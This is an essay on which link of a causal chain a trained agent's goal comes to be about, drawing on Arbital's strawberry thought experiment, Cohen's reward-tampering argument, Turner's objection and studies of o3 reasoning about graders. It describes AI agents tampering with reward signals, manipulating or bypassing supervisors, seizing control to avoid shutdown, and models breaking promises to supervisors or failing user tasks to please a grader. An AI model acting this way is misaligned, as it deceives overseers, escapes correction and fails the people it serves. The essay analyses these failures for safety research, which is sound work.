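# Which cause is the goal? Choosing the right level of causal description when an agent generalizes an objective

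## Which link in a causal chain a goal is about

People teach goals by giving evidence of them, such as a trainer's reward to a dog or a robot, an annotator's picture labels, or an employer's written instruction. The evidence comes at the end of a causal chain, in which each event causes the next, and the learner has to work out which event the goal is about and how specifically to describe it. Philosophers have worked on parts of this problem for decades. Those who study causation ask how specific a cause should be and which conditions make a difference to an effect. Those who study the mind ask why a belief is about a dog rather than the image of the dog on the retina. Researchers in AI safety meet a related difficulty when a trained system competently pursues something its makers did not intend, but no established theory connects these three areas of research.

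A thought experiment about a strawberry shows the problem on a small scale. It comes from Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on a wiki about mathematics and AI safety. Some people want an AI agent to make sure that there is a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam. They teach it by example: objects go on the pedestal, and a person presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. After training, the agent can put objects of its own making on the pedestal. Arbital's chain starts at a strawberry farm and gives the placing and the labelling to two different people. With one person and a start at the shop, the chain has five links, a link being one event or variable:

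1. Someone buys a strawberry.
2. The strawberry is on the pedestal.
3. The person sees it.
4. She judges that it is a strawberry.
5. She presses the button.

The button press is the reward signal, meaning the number, label or press that the learner receives as evidence of success. The strawberry on the pedestal is the target, the link that the people's goal is about. "Later" links are closer to the reward signal. Much of the literature calls them proximal and the earlier ones distal.

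An agent can go wrong if its goal is about a link too early or too late in the causal chain. If the goal is about the purchase, the agent buys up the shop's berries and leaves the pedestal bare. If it is about what the person sees or judges, a realistic plastic strawberry satisfies the goal. If it is about the button, the agent can build a small robot to press it. The plastic strawberry and the robot are Arbital's examples; the purchase example is an addition to cover the early end of the chain. In the table, "sees one" means that the person has the visual experience of a strawberry, which a good replica also produces.

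| What happens | Berry bought | Strawberry on pedestal | Person sees one | Person judges it one | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful training case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nothing bought, nothing shown | no | no | no | no | no |
| Agent hoards berries | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Agent makes a replica | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent's robot presses the button | no | no | no | no | yes |

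If training runs smoothly and contains only cases like the top two rows, it fits five different goals equally well. Only the lower rows, where the agent has gained new options, distinguish the goals. Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. The hoarder's button isn't pressed, so continued feedback would count against its goal. With the replica and the robot, the button is pressed, so a learner that checks its success by the button detects no error.

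The strawberry also causes a pattern of pixels in the agent's webcam, on a side branch of the same causal chain. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes an agent that learns a goal about the pixels and satisfies it by holding a picture in front of the lens.

### Position and grain

Talk of the right "level" of causal description conflates two choices. The first is which link in the causal chain the goal is about (its position). The second is how specifically to describe that link (the grain), as in the choice between "scarlet", "red" and "coloured".

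In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober distinguish two ways a theory of perceptual belief can be wrong about what a belief is about. Suppose that dogs cause a certain retinal state, which causes a certain belief, and that foxes seen at a distance sometimes cause the same belief. A theory might wrongly treat the belief as being about the retinal state. Roche and Sober call this error diachronic because it picks the wrong link in a causal chain that runs over time, from an earlier cause to the dog, the retinal state and the belief. A theory might also wrongly treat the belief as being about "a dog or a fox at a distance". They call this error synchronic because the two candidates hold at the same moment. The presence of a dog doesn't cause it to be true that there is a dog or a fox at a distance, but logically entails it. They prove that a large family of purely probabilistic theories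 can avoid either error but not both.

The diagram also applies to goals, though goals are outside Roche and Sober's subject. "A ripe strawberry is on the pedestal" entails "a strawberry is on the pedestal", which entails "a fruit is on the pedestal", but none of these causes the next. The strawberry's being there doesn't cause a fruit to be there a moment later, but it does cause the person to see the strawberry, which is a later link in the causal chain.

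Either kind of error could lead the agent to put the plastic replica on the pedestal. The agent may have the right link but describe it too coarsely, for example as "a red, strawberry-shaped object is on the pedestal", or its goal may be about the person's judgement. Sending the person home and disconnecting the button would tell these apart, because an agent with the coarse description would still have reason to put plastic on the pedestal, while an agent with a goal about her judgement would not. The distinction matters in practice because the two errors need different remedies. Training cases in which the person spots a plastic berry and withholds the button press would be evidence against the coarse description but not against the goal about her judgement, since she judged correctly in those cases.

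Arbital points out that a description of the object can become so elaborate that it contains a model of the person looking at it, as in "an object with whatever features would make her call it a strawberry". Such a description is nominally about the second link, but an agent that pursued it would behave much like one whose goal was about the fourth. So it isn't enough to check that a learned goal mentions the pedestal and not the person.

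### Causal models, interventions and screening off

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame, if the meat is on the grill. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

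Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes, while the other equations stay the same. The intervention can change what comes after the variable in the causal chain, but not what comes before it. For example, if we set the flame to 1 by some independent means, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays at 3.

The strawberry chain is a model of the same kind, with each variable equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

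- Pedestal = Bought × Carried
- Seen = Pedestal
- Judged = Seen
- Pressed = Judged

"Carried" records whether someone takes the berry from the shop to the pedestal, the step the hoarder omits. The replica is an intervention on Seen, in which the agent replaces the equation "Seen = Pedestal" with "Seen = 1". The robot is an intervention on Pressed. In both cases every variable before the intervention stays at 0, including the one the people wanted.

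Observing a variable and setting it therefore support different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Air pressure drives both the barometer and the weather, so a low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. In the usual notation, where "do" marks an intervention, Pr(storm | low reading) is greater than Pr(storm), while Pr(storm | do(low reading)) equals Pr(storm). Likewise, when the person presses the button in the ordinary way, the press is good evidence of a strawberry, but a robot's press produces no strawberry.

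This contrast yields a test for causation, which philosophers call interventionist. In given background circumstances, X is a total cause of Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y. The intervention has to be clean:

- It alone must fix the value of X.
- It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving a patient a pill breaks this rule if the patient recovers because of the attention and not the drug.
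- It must not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. An experimenter who reads the air pressure and then sets the barometer to match breaks this one.
- It must leave alone any other causes of Y that do not lie on the path through X.

X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y even when interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes, so adding a nerve impulse between the judgement and the press would make the judgement an indirect cause of the press.

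In the strawberry example, four things pass the test for a total cause of the button press: buying the strawberry (given that someone carries it), its being on the pedestal, seeing it, and judging it. Only the judging passes as a direct cause. Causation alone therefore doesn't pick out the intended goal, since looking for a total cause of the reward signal leaves four candidates and looking for the direct cause selects one that nobody meant.

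The remaining tool is screening off, a relation between probabilities. One variable screens off another from an effect when, once the first is known, the second adds no information about the effect. In Roche and Sober's version, Q screens off P from R when Pr(R | Q and P) = Pr(R | Q) and Pr(R | not-Q and P) = Pr(R | not-Q).

Suppose that the person judges "strawberry" in 95% of cases where there is one and in 5% of cases where there is not. She presses the button 98% of the time when she has judged "strawberry", and by accident 1% of the time when she has not. A strawberry on the pedestal then raises the probability of a press from about 6% to about 93%. But once her judgement is known, the strawberry makes no further difference. The probability is 98% if she judged "strawberry" and 1% if she did not, whether or not a strawberry is there. Her judgement therefore screens off the strawberry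 from the press. The strawberry does not screen off her judgement, because even when there is a real strawberry, the probability of a press is 98% or 1% depending on what she judged. Arbital argues from mistakes like hers that later links predict the labels better. If she never misjudged, strawberry and judgement would always occur together and knowing either would make the other redundant, so the asymmetry shows only when she makes mistakes.

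Statistics alone may not reveal the direction of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a chain from X through Y to Z, the same chain reversed, and a structure in which Y causes both X and Z all show the same pattern of screening off. Distinguishing them requires information about timing or interventions. The entry also warns that screening off can fail when a variable is too coarse. If the person presses only when she is very sure, and real berries make her surer than replicas do, then the fact that she judged "strawberry" no longer screens off the berry, although her exact degree of confidence would. So how finely someone describes one link can change the apparent relations among the others.

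### What was meant, what the agent pursues, what to infer

The question "Which link is the goal about?" is still ambiguous, because "the goal" could mean what the people intended when they set up the training, what the agent came to pursue as a result, or what a good interpreter, given the same evidence, should infer that the people intended.

What the people meant depends on their intentions, their purposes and, where they used words, the conventions of their language, not on how well anyone else reads the evidence. Philosophers of language make the same distinction about speech, and Devitt (2021) devotes a chapter of *Overlooking Conventions* to the confusion between what constitutes meaning and how hearers interpret it. Even a reasonable interpreter can therefore be wrong about what the people meant. If every training strawberry happened to have its green leaves on, a careful learner might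 conclude that the leaves mattered, even though the people had never thought about them.

An agent can also test the wrong thing when trying to work out its goal. In an example from Arbital, an agent is unsure whether the positive label stands for strawberries or for button presses, so it presses the button with no strawberry present. The label comes back positive. The agent can correctly conclude that pressing the button produces the label, but it has learned nothing about what the people were trying to convey. It would have done better to describe the two possibilities and ask which one they meant.

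What an agent comes to pursue depends on the training process and the kind of system being trained. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, uses a causal graph of training to predict how much training would strengthen each candidate motivation if the agent acted on it. (The essay uses "motivation" to predict what a system does, without assuming anything about its inner workings.) Suppose an agent seeks a high reward number in the log files, but training uses a separate copy of the number. Editing the files would gain the agent no reward in training. But if its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both copies, training strengthens the motivation even though the log files play no part in training. Position in the causal structure matters here too, but people's intentions matter only insofar as they shape the reward. The essay concludes that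 when the reward signal is flawed, the intended motivation is generally not the one that training favours most.

This argument relies on a simplified model, and no experiment in the essay measures how often training goes that way. Intended motivations may survive anyway, because training rarely optimizes behaviour to the limit and because a system may start out disposed towards them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might matter most. It also stresses that different motivations can produce near-identical behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. In the strawberry table, for example, five goals fit the training rows equally well.

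The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways a system's goals can conflict with its developers' intentions. In goal misspecification, people give the system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In goal misgeneralization, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. An agent that had always found a coin in the same place still went there after researchers moved the coin. We can call either of these a failure only if we know what people intended, but knowing this would not have let us predict which goal the agent acquired.

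An agent can also infer the intended goal correctly and still pursue a different one. *The behavioral selection model* describes tests in which developers offer an AI high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A reward-seeking AI takes the offer, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. It understands what its developers want. In the strawberry room, a similar agent could explain that the button stands for strawberries and still send the robot.

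## Why predicting the reward well favours the latest cause

Suppose the agent in the strawberry room looks for whichever concept best predicts the button. Arbital argues that this search favours the end of the causal chain, even if the people choose their examples carefully and mean to teach only strawberries.

Each link in the causal chain passes on the influence of the one before it and adds errors of its own. Strawberries affect the button press only through the person's judgement, so a concept about her judgement already captures their effect on the button. It also accounts for the replicas that fooled her, which a concept about strawberries can't.

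The same reasoning applies one link later in the causal chain. In Arbital's example, the person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while the object being shown is a scarf. Neither strawberries nor her beliefs about strawberries explain that positive label. To predict it, a learner has to notice that stray banana peels make positive labels more likely, and its concept then covers anything that causes the button to be pressed.

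When each link screens off the earlier ones from the label, the data processing inequality implies that an earlier link never carries more information about the label than a later one. In this example, they would carry the same amount if nobody ever made a mistake, and a learner that preferred simpler concepts could then keep the strawberry as its goal. So the argument depends on people making mistakes, though few are needed.

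### How many labels it takes

In an invented example, half the objects are strawberries, the person judges 95% of objects correctly, and the button matches her judgement 99% of the time. When there is a strawberry, she can press the button in two ways: she judges correctly and presses it (0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405), or she misjudges and presses it by accident (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005). The total is 94.1%, which is also the chance that the button stays up when there is no strawberry. "Strawberry" therefore predicts the button with 94.1% accuracy, and "judged a strawberry" predicts it with 99%.

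Even five percentage points can matter to a learner that weighs hypotheses by probability, because it scores each hypothesis by the probability it gave to each label. A label given probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to the hypothesis's loss, so confident mistakes add a lot. For a hypothesis that errs at a known rate e, the average loss per label is −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.

| Concept | Accuracy in predicting the button | Average cost per label |
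|---|---|---|
| Strawberry on pedestal | 94.1% | 0.323 bits |
| Person judges it one | 99% | 0.081 bits |
| Button pressed | 100% | 0 bits |

Moving from the first concept to the second saves about 0.24 bits per label, but the second, later concept is harder to state because it needs a model of a person and what fools her. Suppose it takes 100 extra bits to state, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability (the probability the learner gives it before seeing any evidence). The learner then starts at odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against the second concept. After n labels, the base-2 logarithm of the odds in its favour is on average 0.243n − 100, which passes zero at about 410 labels. By 500 labels, the odds are more than two million to one in its favour.

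This result depends on several assumptions about the learner's prior. The prior has to give the later concept some probability, because no number of labels can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. The penalty for complexity also has to be fixed. If the learner instead incurred a penalty every time it used a complicated concept, say in computing time, it might never switch. The 100-bit penalty is also a guess. With a penalty of 10,000 bits, the learner would switch after about 41,000 labels, while a learner that already had a good model of people would need only enough bits to point to it. Arbital raises this last case as a concern, describing an agent that understands only strawberries during development, so that its concept looks right throughout testing, and comes to understand the person's psychology later.

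The calculation also favours the later concept by assuming that the learner can read the person's judgement directly. In fact, the learner has to predict her mistakes from what it can observe. If it could predict only half of them, the saving would fall to about 0.11 bits per label and the switch would come after about 930 labels. If her mistakes followed no pattern the learner could detect, there would be no saving, and the learner would keep favouring the strawberry however many labels it saw. Arbital accordingly proposes that a toy experiment on this problem should include a labeller who sometimes errs in a regular way. The saving depends on how predictable the mistakes are, and an agent that gets better at modelling people will predict more of them.

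### Why experiments make it worse

When old data can't separate two hypotheses, the usual remedy is an experiment, but here the experiment is biased towards the button hypothesis. If the agent presses the button with nothing on the pedestal, it gets a positive label. The strawberry hypothesis gave that label a probability of 5.9%, so it loses about 4.1 bits to the button hypothesis. Twenty-five such presses outweigh a 100-bit handicap against the button hypothesis, whereas passive observation needed hundreds of labels.

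Other experiments give the same result. If the agent fools the person with a plastic replica, she presses the button, which is evidence that the goal is her judgement and not strawberries. If the agent puts a real strawberry on the pedestal but disconnects the button, no label arrives, which is again evidence against strawberries as the goal. The label is the last link in the causal chain, so whenever the agent makes one link occur without another, the label matches the later one.

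These results show only what produces the label, not what people mean by it. An agent that distinguished the two could run the same experiment and disregard the result, as an engineer would disregard a thermostat reading taken while holding a match to the sensor.

Adding a second supervisor doesn't remove the problem either. Arbital gives the example of one who watches the scene and presses an override button whenever the first supervisor is fooled by a fake. The override is one more cause of the final label, and a capable agent can model, manipulate or bypass the second supervisor as well.

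### Two models of where reward comes from

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) build a general argument on this kind of experiment. They mainly discuss reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it a high reward. They consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and conclude that it can never "disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

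In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between zero and one, accurately reporting how good the world is. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as reward. At least two models of the world fit everything the agent has seen. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. Other models also fit, such as one in which reward equals the number travelling down a particular wire. The distal and proximal models predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, which has not happened yet.

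The argument then needs six assumptions, each of which someone could deny.

| Assumption | A way to deny it |
|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would. | In a narrow task, learned habits may score well without any such hypotheses. |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | This isn't inevitable: Cohen has designed an agent that violates it. |
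| 3. It does not start out finding the distal model far more plausible. | For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth. |
| 4. It can test the two models cheaply. | If an agent cares only about its next few rewards, an experiment uses up much of what it cares about. |
| 5. With enough possible actions, some way of seizing lasting control probably exists. | Confinement might leave the agent without one. |
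| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one if winning is possible. | The agent may not be far enough ahead of the people who want to stop it. |

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, in which the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the distal model is false. The last two assumptions lead from the experiment to disaster. Cohen reasons that an agent caught tampering in a small way would soon be switched off and lose its long-term reward. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore do better to take control of everything that could ever prevent a high reward.

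This argument is stronger than Arbital's in one way, because it doesn't depend on mistakes. Although the box is never wrong and the camera has never misread it, the agent can still create a case where the two models disagree. But the argument applies only to an agent that plans and acts, while Arbital's also applies to a system that only sorts pictures.

Most of the dispute is about the third assumption, which concerns the same quantity as the 100 bits above: how much less plausible the later cause is before the evidence comes in. Cohen expects the gap to be small for any agent that does economically useful work, because it must understand computers and cameras anyway, and a hypothesis about one more camera then costs little. One of the hosts suggests widening the gap on purpose. The trainers could hold up the paper themselves a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards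 don't count. Cohen replies that they would have to tell it through some signal, such as another button, and that the proximal model can absorb the signal: reward is what the camera sees, provided nobody has pressed that button. The patched model is more complicated, though, and Cohen would like someone to find out whether enough such moves could make an agent dismiss it. (Designers have other remedies too, such as keeping the agent's plans close to the training cases.)

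The same host asks whether the harm really comes from the agent's fear of interference, which it would have under either model. Cohen grants that an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power too. But the number on the box is stipulated to track how good the world is, so the results would be good. If a person who reports how satisfied she is replaces the box, an agent with the distal model has a reason not to take over, because she might not like it. In both cases, the harm comes from the agent having a goal about the wrong link in the causal chain.

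### Turner's objection

Both arguments go from what an agent believes about its reward to what it pursues. The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects that inference in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay that the hosts of Hear This Idea put to Cohen. In many common training methods, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever processing came before it. If the person presses the button while the agent is recognizing a strawberry and carrying it to the pedestal, the press strengthens recognizing and carrying. If the agent later works out that the button drives its training, this gives it no motive to press the button. It may even have a motive not to, since pressing the button would train it to do that instead of fetching strawberries.

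One of the hosts compares this with breeding dogs. Instead of giving a dog treats, someone takes a litter of ten, picks the dog that does the task best and breeds from it. The descendants get better at the task without ever learning that anyone is selecting them. Selecting for high scores equally selects for whatever always goes with them, which in the strawberry room includes putting strawberries on pedestals.

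If Turner is right, we can use the 410 labels to work out when an agent would change its mind about what predicts the button, but not when it would change its goal. That seems correct as a matter of logic, since a person can know that a drug would bring her more pleasure than her friends do and still prefer her friends.

Cohen has two replies. First, in some tasks the agent must discover what counts as success. Suppose an agent plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what raises the score and the remaining rounds doing it. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, whether or not anyone calls that observation "reward", and it can interfere with that observation. Second, it would be strange for a system to collect reward far better than any human without trying to.

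The first reply shows that such an agent must pay attention to the score, but not that it would prefer a high score to a well-played game. Human players also use the score to learn what a game is about, yet few would count editing the scoreboard as a win. The second reply works best for agents that face many unfamiliar tasks, and Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system can be an exception. Turner's defenders say that a chess program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning at chess. He regards these as two descriptions of the same agent, one that started with an enormous bias towards the distal model. On his account, Turner is denying the third assumption, and the question becomes which training processes produce such a bias.

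A language model has read about rewards, graders and unit tests before its reinforcement learning begins. This weakens part of Turner's original case, which was that training can only strengthen thoughts an agent already has, and that a young agent has no thoughts about reward. Turner has since conceded this point and now considers reward-directed systems more likely than in 2022, while still predicting that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make a system mainly pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Turner's criterion for such a system is that it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

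### Whether models reason about the grader

Several recent studies have looked for signs of this in OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3 during a stage of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They counted cases of "metagaming", in which the model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its instructions, such as hidden tests or what a scoring program checks. This reasoning became more common on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because it also happened in a setting where the length stayed roughly constant. The model also increasingly searched its environment for a grader, the process that scores its output.

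A model that reasons about a grader does not necessarily act to please it. In one of these tests, the model answers a survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It considered more and more ideas about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. The later changes in o3 are also hard to interpret. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. The model may have stopped reasoning that way, or it may have stopped writing it down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on how to tell. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. It is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and, for a different model, in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

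Behaviour under conflict is better evidence. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a setting with both direct instructions and hints about reward, where the model came to favour the hints more strongly as capabilities training went on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy was trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

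| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in capabilities training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capabilities training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A similar experiment with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed the same trend on average across 14 evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's preference and that of users, leadership or EU law, the model followed the grader's more often as training progressed. When the conflict was between two of the others, its choices changed little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase in following the grader was clear in some evaluations and doubtful in others,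 and none of these versions of o3 had been through safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So the representation helps the model earn reward at least some of the time, and training would strengthen it when it does.

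None of this quite meets Turner's test. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task gets both the completed task and the reward, so the experiment doesn't make it choose between them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that comes closer. A user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while stray metadata mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4, which fails the task but satisfies the grader. This transcript was selected as an illustration, so it shows only that such choices occur. The paper also reports that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 directed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. Those rates are well short of what we would see if the models reliably put reward first, but they are hard to reconcile with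 the view that models don't aim at reward at all. Turner's own account of training can explain them, since these models already had the idea of a grader and training rewarded them for using it.

The experiments also leave open which late link in the causal chain the model has adopted as its goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further end, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several possible goals. An AI might care about the reward that follows from its current action or the reward for the whole episode. It might instead want to be the system that developers select and deploy, even if that means getting less reward. Deployment comes after the button press and the training update in the causal chain, so predicting the labels gives an agent no reason to consider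 it. If a system did acquire this last goal, selection or the system's own planning would have to explain it.

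## Proportionality: how specific a cause should be

An agent that has settled on a link in the causal chain still has to decide how specifically to describe it. Philosophers usually discuss this choice with an example that Stephen Yablo published in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. "She pecked because the target was scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference, since she would have pecked at crimson too. "She pecked because the target was coloured" is too general, since she would not have pecked at a blue target. "She pecked because the target was red" seems right. Philosophers call a cause proportional to its effect when it is neither too specific nor too general.

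In the strawberry room, let the effect be the person's approval, meaning that she judges the object on the pedestal to be a strawberry. Three candidate causes are "a strawberry from this farm", "a strawberry" and "a fruit", which describe the same causal link at different levels of detail.

### Yablo's test

Yablo's test relies on a counterfactual kind of screening off. A condition C screens off another condition C* from an effect E if E would still have occurred had C occurred without C*. The probabilistic screening off described earlier compared two links, the strawberry and the judgement. Yablo's test compares a more general and a more specific version of the same condition. Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* gives the definitions:

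- C is enough for E if C screens off every more specific version of itself.
- C is required for E if no more general version of C screens it off.
- C is proportional to E if it is both enough and required.

| Candidate cause | What to ask | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry from this farm | Would she have approved of a strawberry from another farm? | Yes | Not required: too specific |
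| Fruit | Would she have approved of a fruit that wasn't a strawberry? | No | Not enough: too general |
| Strawberry | Both of the above | Yes, then no | Enough and required |

The result for "strawberry" assumes that nothing else on the pedestal would have fooled her, so realistic replicas would change the result. It also assumes fixed surroundings. She wouldn't have approved of a strawberry in the dark, so "strawberry" doesn't screen off "strawberry in good light" and, strictly speaking, isn't enough.

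*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the survey's companion article, discusses this difficulty using the example of a pigeon that might have been wearing a blindfold. One response is to use the test only to choose between more and less specific versions of a cause, not to decide which of several simultaneous conditions is the cause and which are background. The same restriction would matter for an agent's goal. If the goal included the lighting, the agent would have a reason to guard the lamps, although the people wanted only a strawberry.

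### Rival formulations

Michael Strevens, in Rubenstein's summary, holds that the right cause is the most general condition that is still causally sufficient for the effect. We can find it by removing detail. We can drop the strawberry's farm, then its size and variety, but replacing "strawberry" with "fruit" makes the condition too general to be sufficient.

In simple cases this agrees with Yablo's test, but the two can differ when there is a backup. Suppose a colleague will put a strawberry on the pedestal if the agent doesn't. If the agent had touched its strawberry without placing it, the person would still have approved. So "the agent touched a strawberry" screens off "the agent put a strawberry on the pedestal", and on Yablo's test placing it wasn't required. Strevens's approach may avoid this result, since touching a strawberry isn't sufficient for approval.

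Sufficiency has its own problem when there is more of something than the effect needs. In an example from J. L. Mackie, a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, although half the sledgehammer would have been enough. Likewise, if the person would approve of half a strawberry, the most general sufficient cause of approval is "at least half a strawberry". An agent with that goal could cut one strawberry in half and use it for two pedestals.

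James Woodward applies proportionality to variables and the equations that connect them. In his earlier version, a cause variable is proportional to the extent that its equation covers all the relevant situations (exhaustiveness), is true in those it covers (accuracy), and matches different values of the cause with different values of the effect (parsimony). In one of his examples, a platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kg. The strawberry column of the table applies the same standards to the person's approval.

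| Values of the platform variable | Values of the strawberry variable | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 kg; not over 1,000 kg | Strawberry; no strawberry | None |
| 1,600 kg; 800 kg | Strawberry from this farm; banana | Not exhaustive, because it covers only two cases |
| 1,600 kg; any other weight | Strawberry from this farm; anything else | Not accurate, because 1,200 kg and other farms' strawberries have the same effect |
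| Every exact weight | Every exact kind of object | Not parsimonious, because many values have the same effect |

Equations like these can fail to exclude details that make no difference. Black holes exist in every relevant case where Sophie sees a red target, so "a red target, and black holes exist" predicts her pecking as well as "a red target" does. If every strawberry in the relevant cases has its green leaves on, "strawberry with leaves" does as well as "strawberry". A learner can use Yablo's test to show that the leaves make no difference by considering a strawberry without them, but the learner has to know what the person would do in that case.

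Woodward later dropped parsimony. In *Proportionality*, a blog post about his book *Causation with a Human Face*, he describes two ways a causal claim can go wrong. It can state a dependency that doesn't exist, as "coloured" does, since Sophie won't peck at just any colour, or omit a real one, as "scarlet" does, since she would also peck at other reds. Omission comes in degrees, so proportionality does too. In *Chapter 8* of the book, Woodward (2021) treats greater proportionality as a defeasible reason to prefer a claim, not as a condition of its truth.

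If parsimony isn't required, nothing is wrong with the last row of the table. A complete list of objects, with the person's reaction to each, contains nothing false and omits nothing. The later version therefore permits the single word "strawberry" but doesn't favour it over the list. An agent with either as its goal would choose the same objects until it met something new, such as a new variety of strawberry. The word might still apply to it, but the list would give no guidance.

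### Better in what sense?

Saying that "strawberry" is a better cause than "strawberry from this farm" can mean three things, which *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* distinguishes.

Proportionality can be read as a claim about which causal statements are true. On this reading, the fact that the strawberry came from this farm did not cause the approval at all. Strevens holds a view of this kind, as do List and Menzies. Yablo writes more cautiously that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidate causes. He adds that we have to trade proportionality off against naturalness, roughly how far a description picks out a real kind of thing.

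It can also be a claim about explanation. The farm's strawberry did cause the approval, but "strawberry" explains it better. Woodward takes this view.

Proportionality can also be a claim about what to say. Saying "a strawberry from this farm caused it" suggests that the farm mattered, which misleads the listener even if the sentence is true. Thomas Bontly traces this to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rule that speakers should say enough for the purpose at hand and no more. Cei Maslen replies that the less specific claim can also carry information the specific one lacks, because if causes have to be sufficient for their effects, "a strawberry caused it" implies that any strawberry would have caused it.

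These readings differ in how much an agent could learn from causal facts alone, although the philosophers aren't writing about goals. If only proportional causes are causes, an agent that correctly identifies the cause of the approval has also found the right level of specificity. On the other two readings, "strawberry" and "strawberry from this farm" are both true causes, and the agent needs a further reason to pursue the more general one.

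### Merging values that have the same effect

Computer scientists face the same question in causal abstraction, which studies when a coarse causal model can replace a detailed one. Chalupka and colleagues developed a method called causal feature learning for problems such as finding what in a camera image makes a self-driving car stop. The image consists of thousands of pixel values, but the cause might be a red traffic light.

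The method starts from a detailed set of possible states. It merges two states, x₁ and x₂, when setting either one from outside gives the same probabilities for the effect:

Pr(Y = y | do(x₁)) = Pr(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y of the effect Y.

If we describe colours by hue, from 0 to 360 degrees, every hue in the red range makes Sophie peck with probability 1, and every other hue with probability 0. The hues therefore merge into two values, red and not red.

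Suppose that in the strawberry room, placing a strawberry from either of two farms wins approval 95% of the time, while placing a banana or a stone wins it 5% of the time. The two kinds of strawberry merge into one value because they have the same effect, and so do the banana and the stone. Merging strawberries and bananas into "fruit" would fail the "enough" half of Yablo's test, because the chance of approval would be 95% or 5% depending on the fruit. Keeping the farms apart would fail the "required" half, because it preserves a distinction that doesn't affect approval. The proportional variable is the coarsest one whose values all have definite effects.

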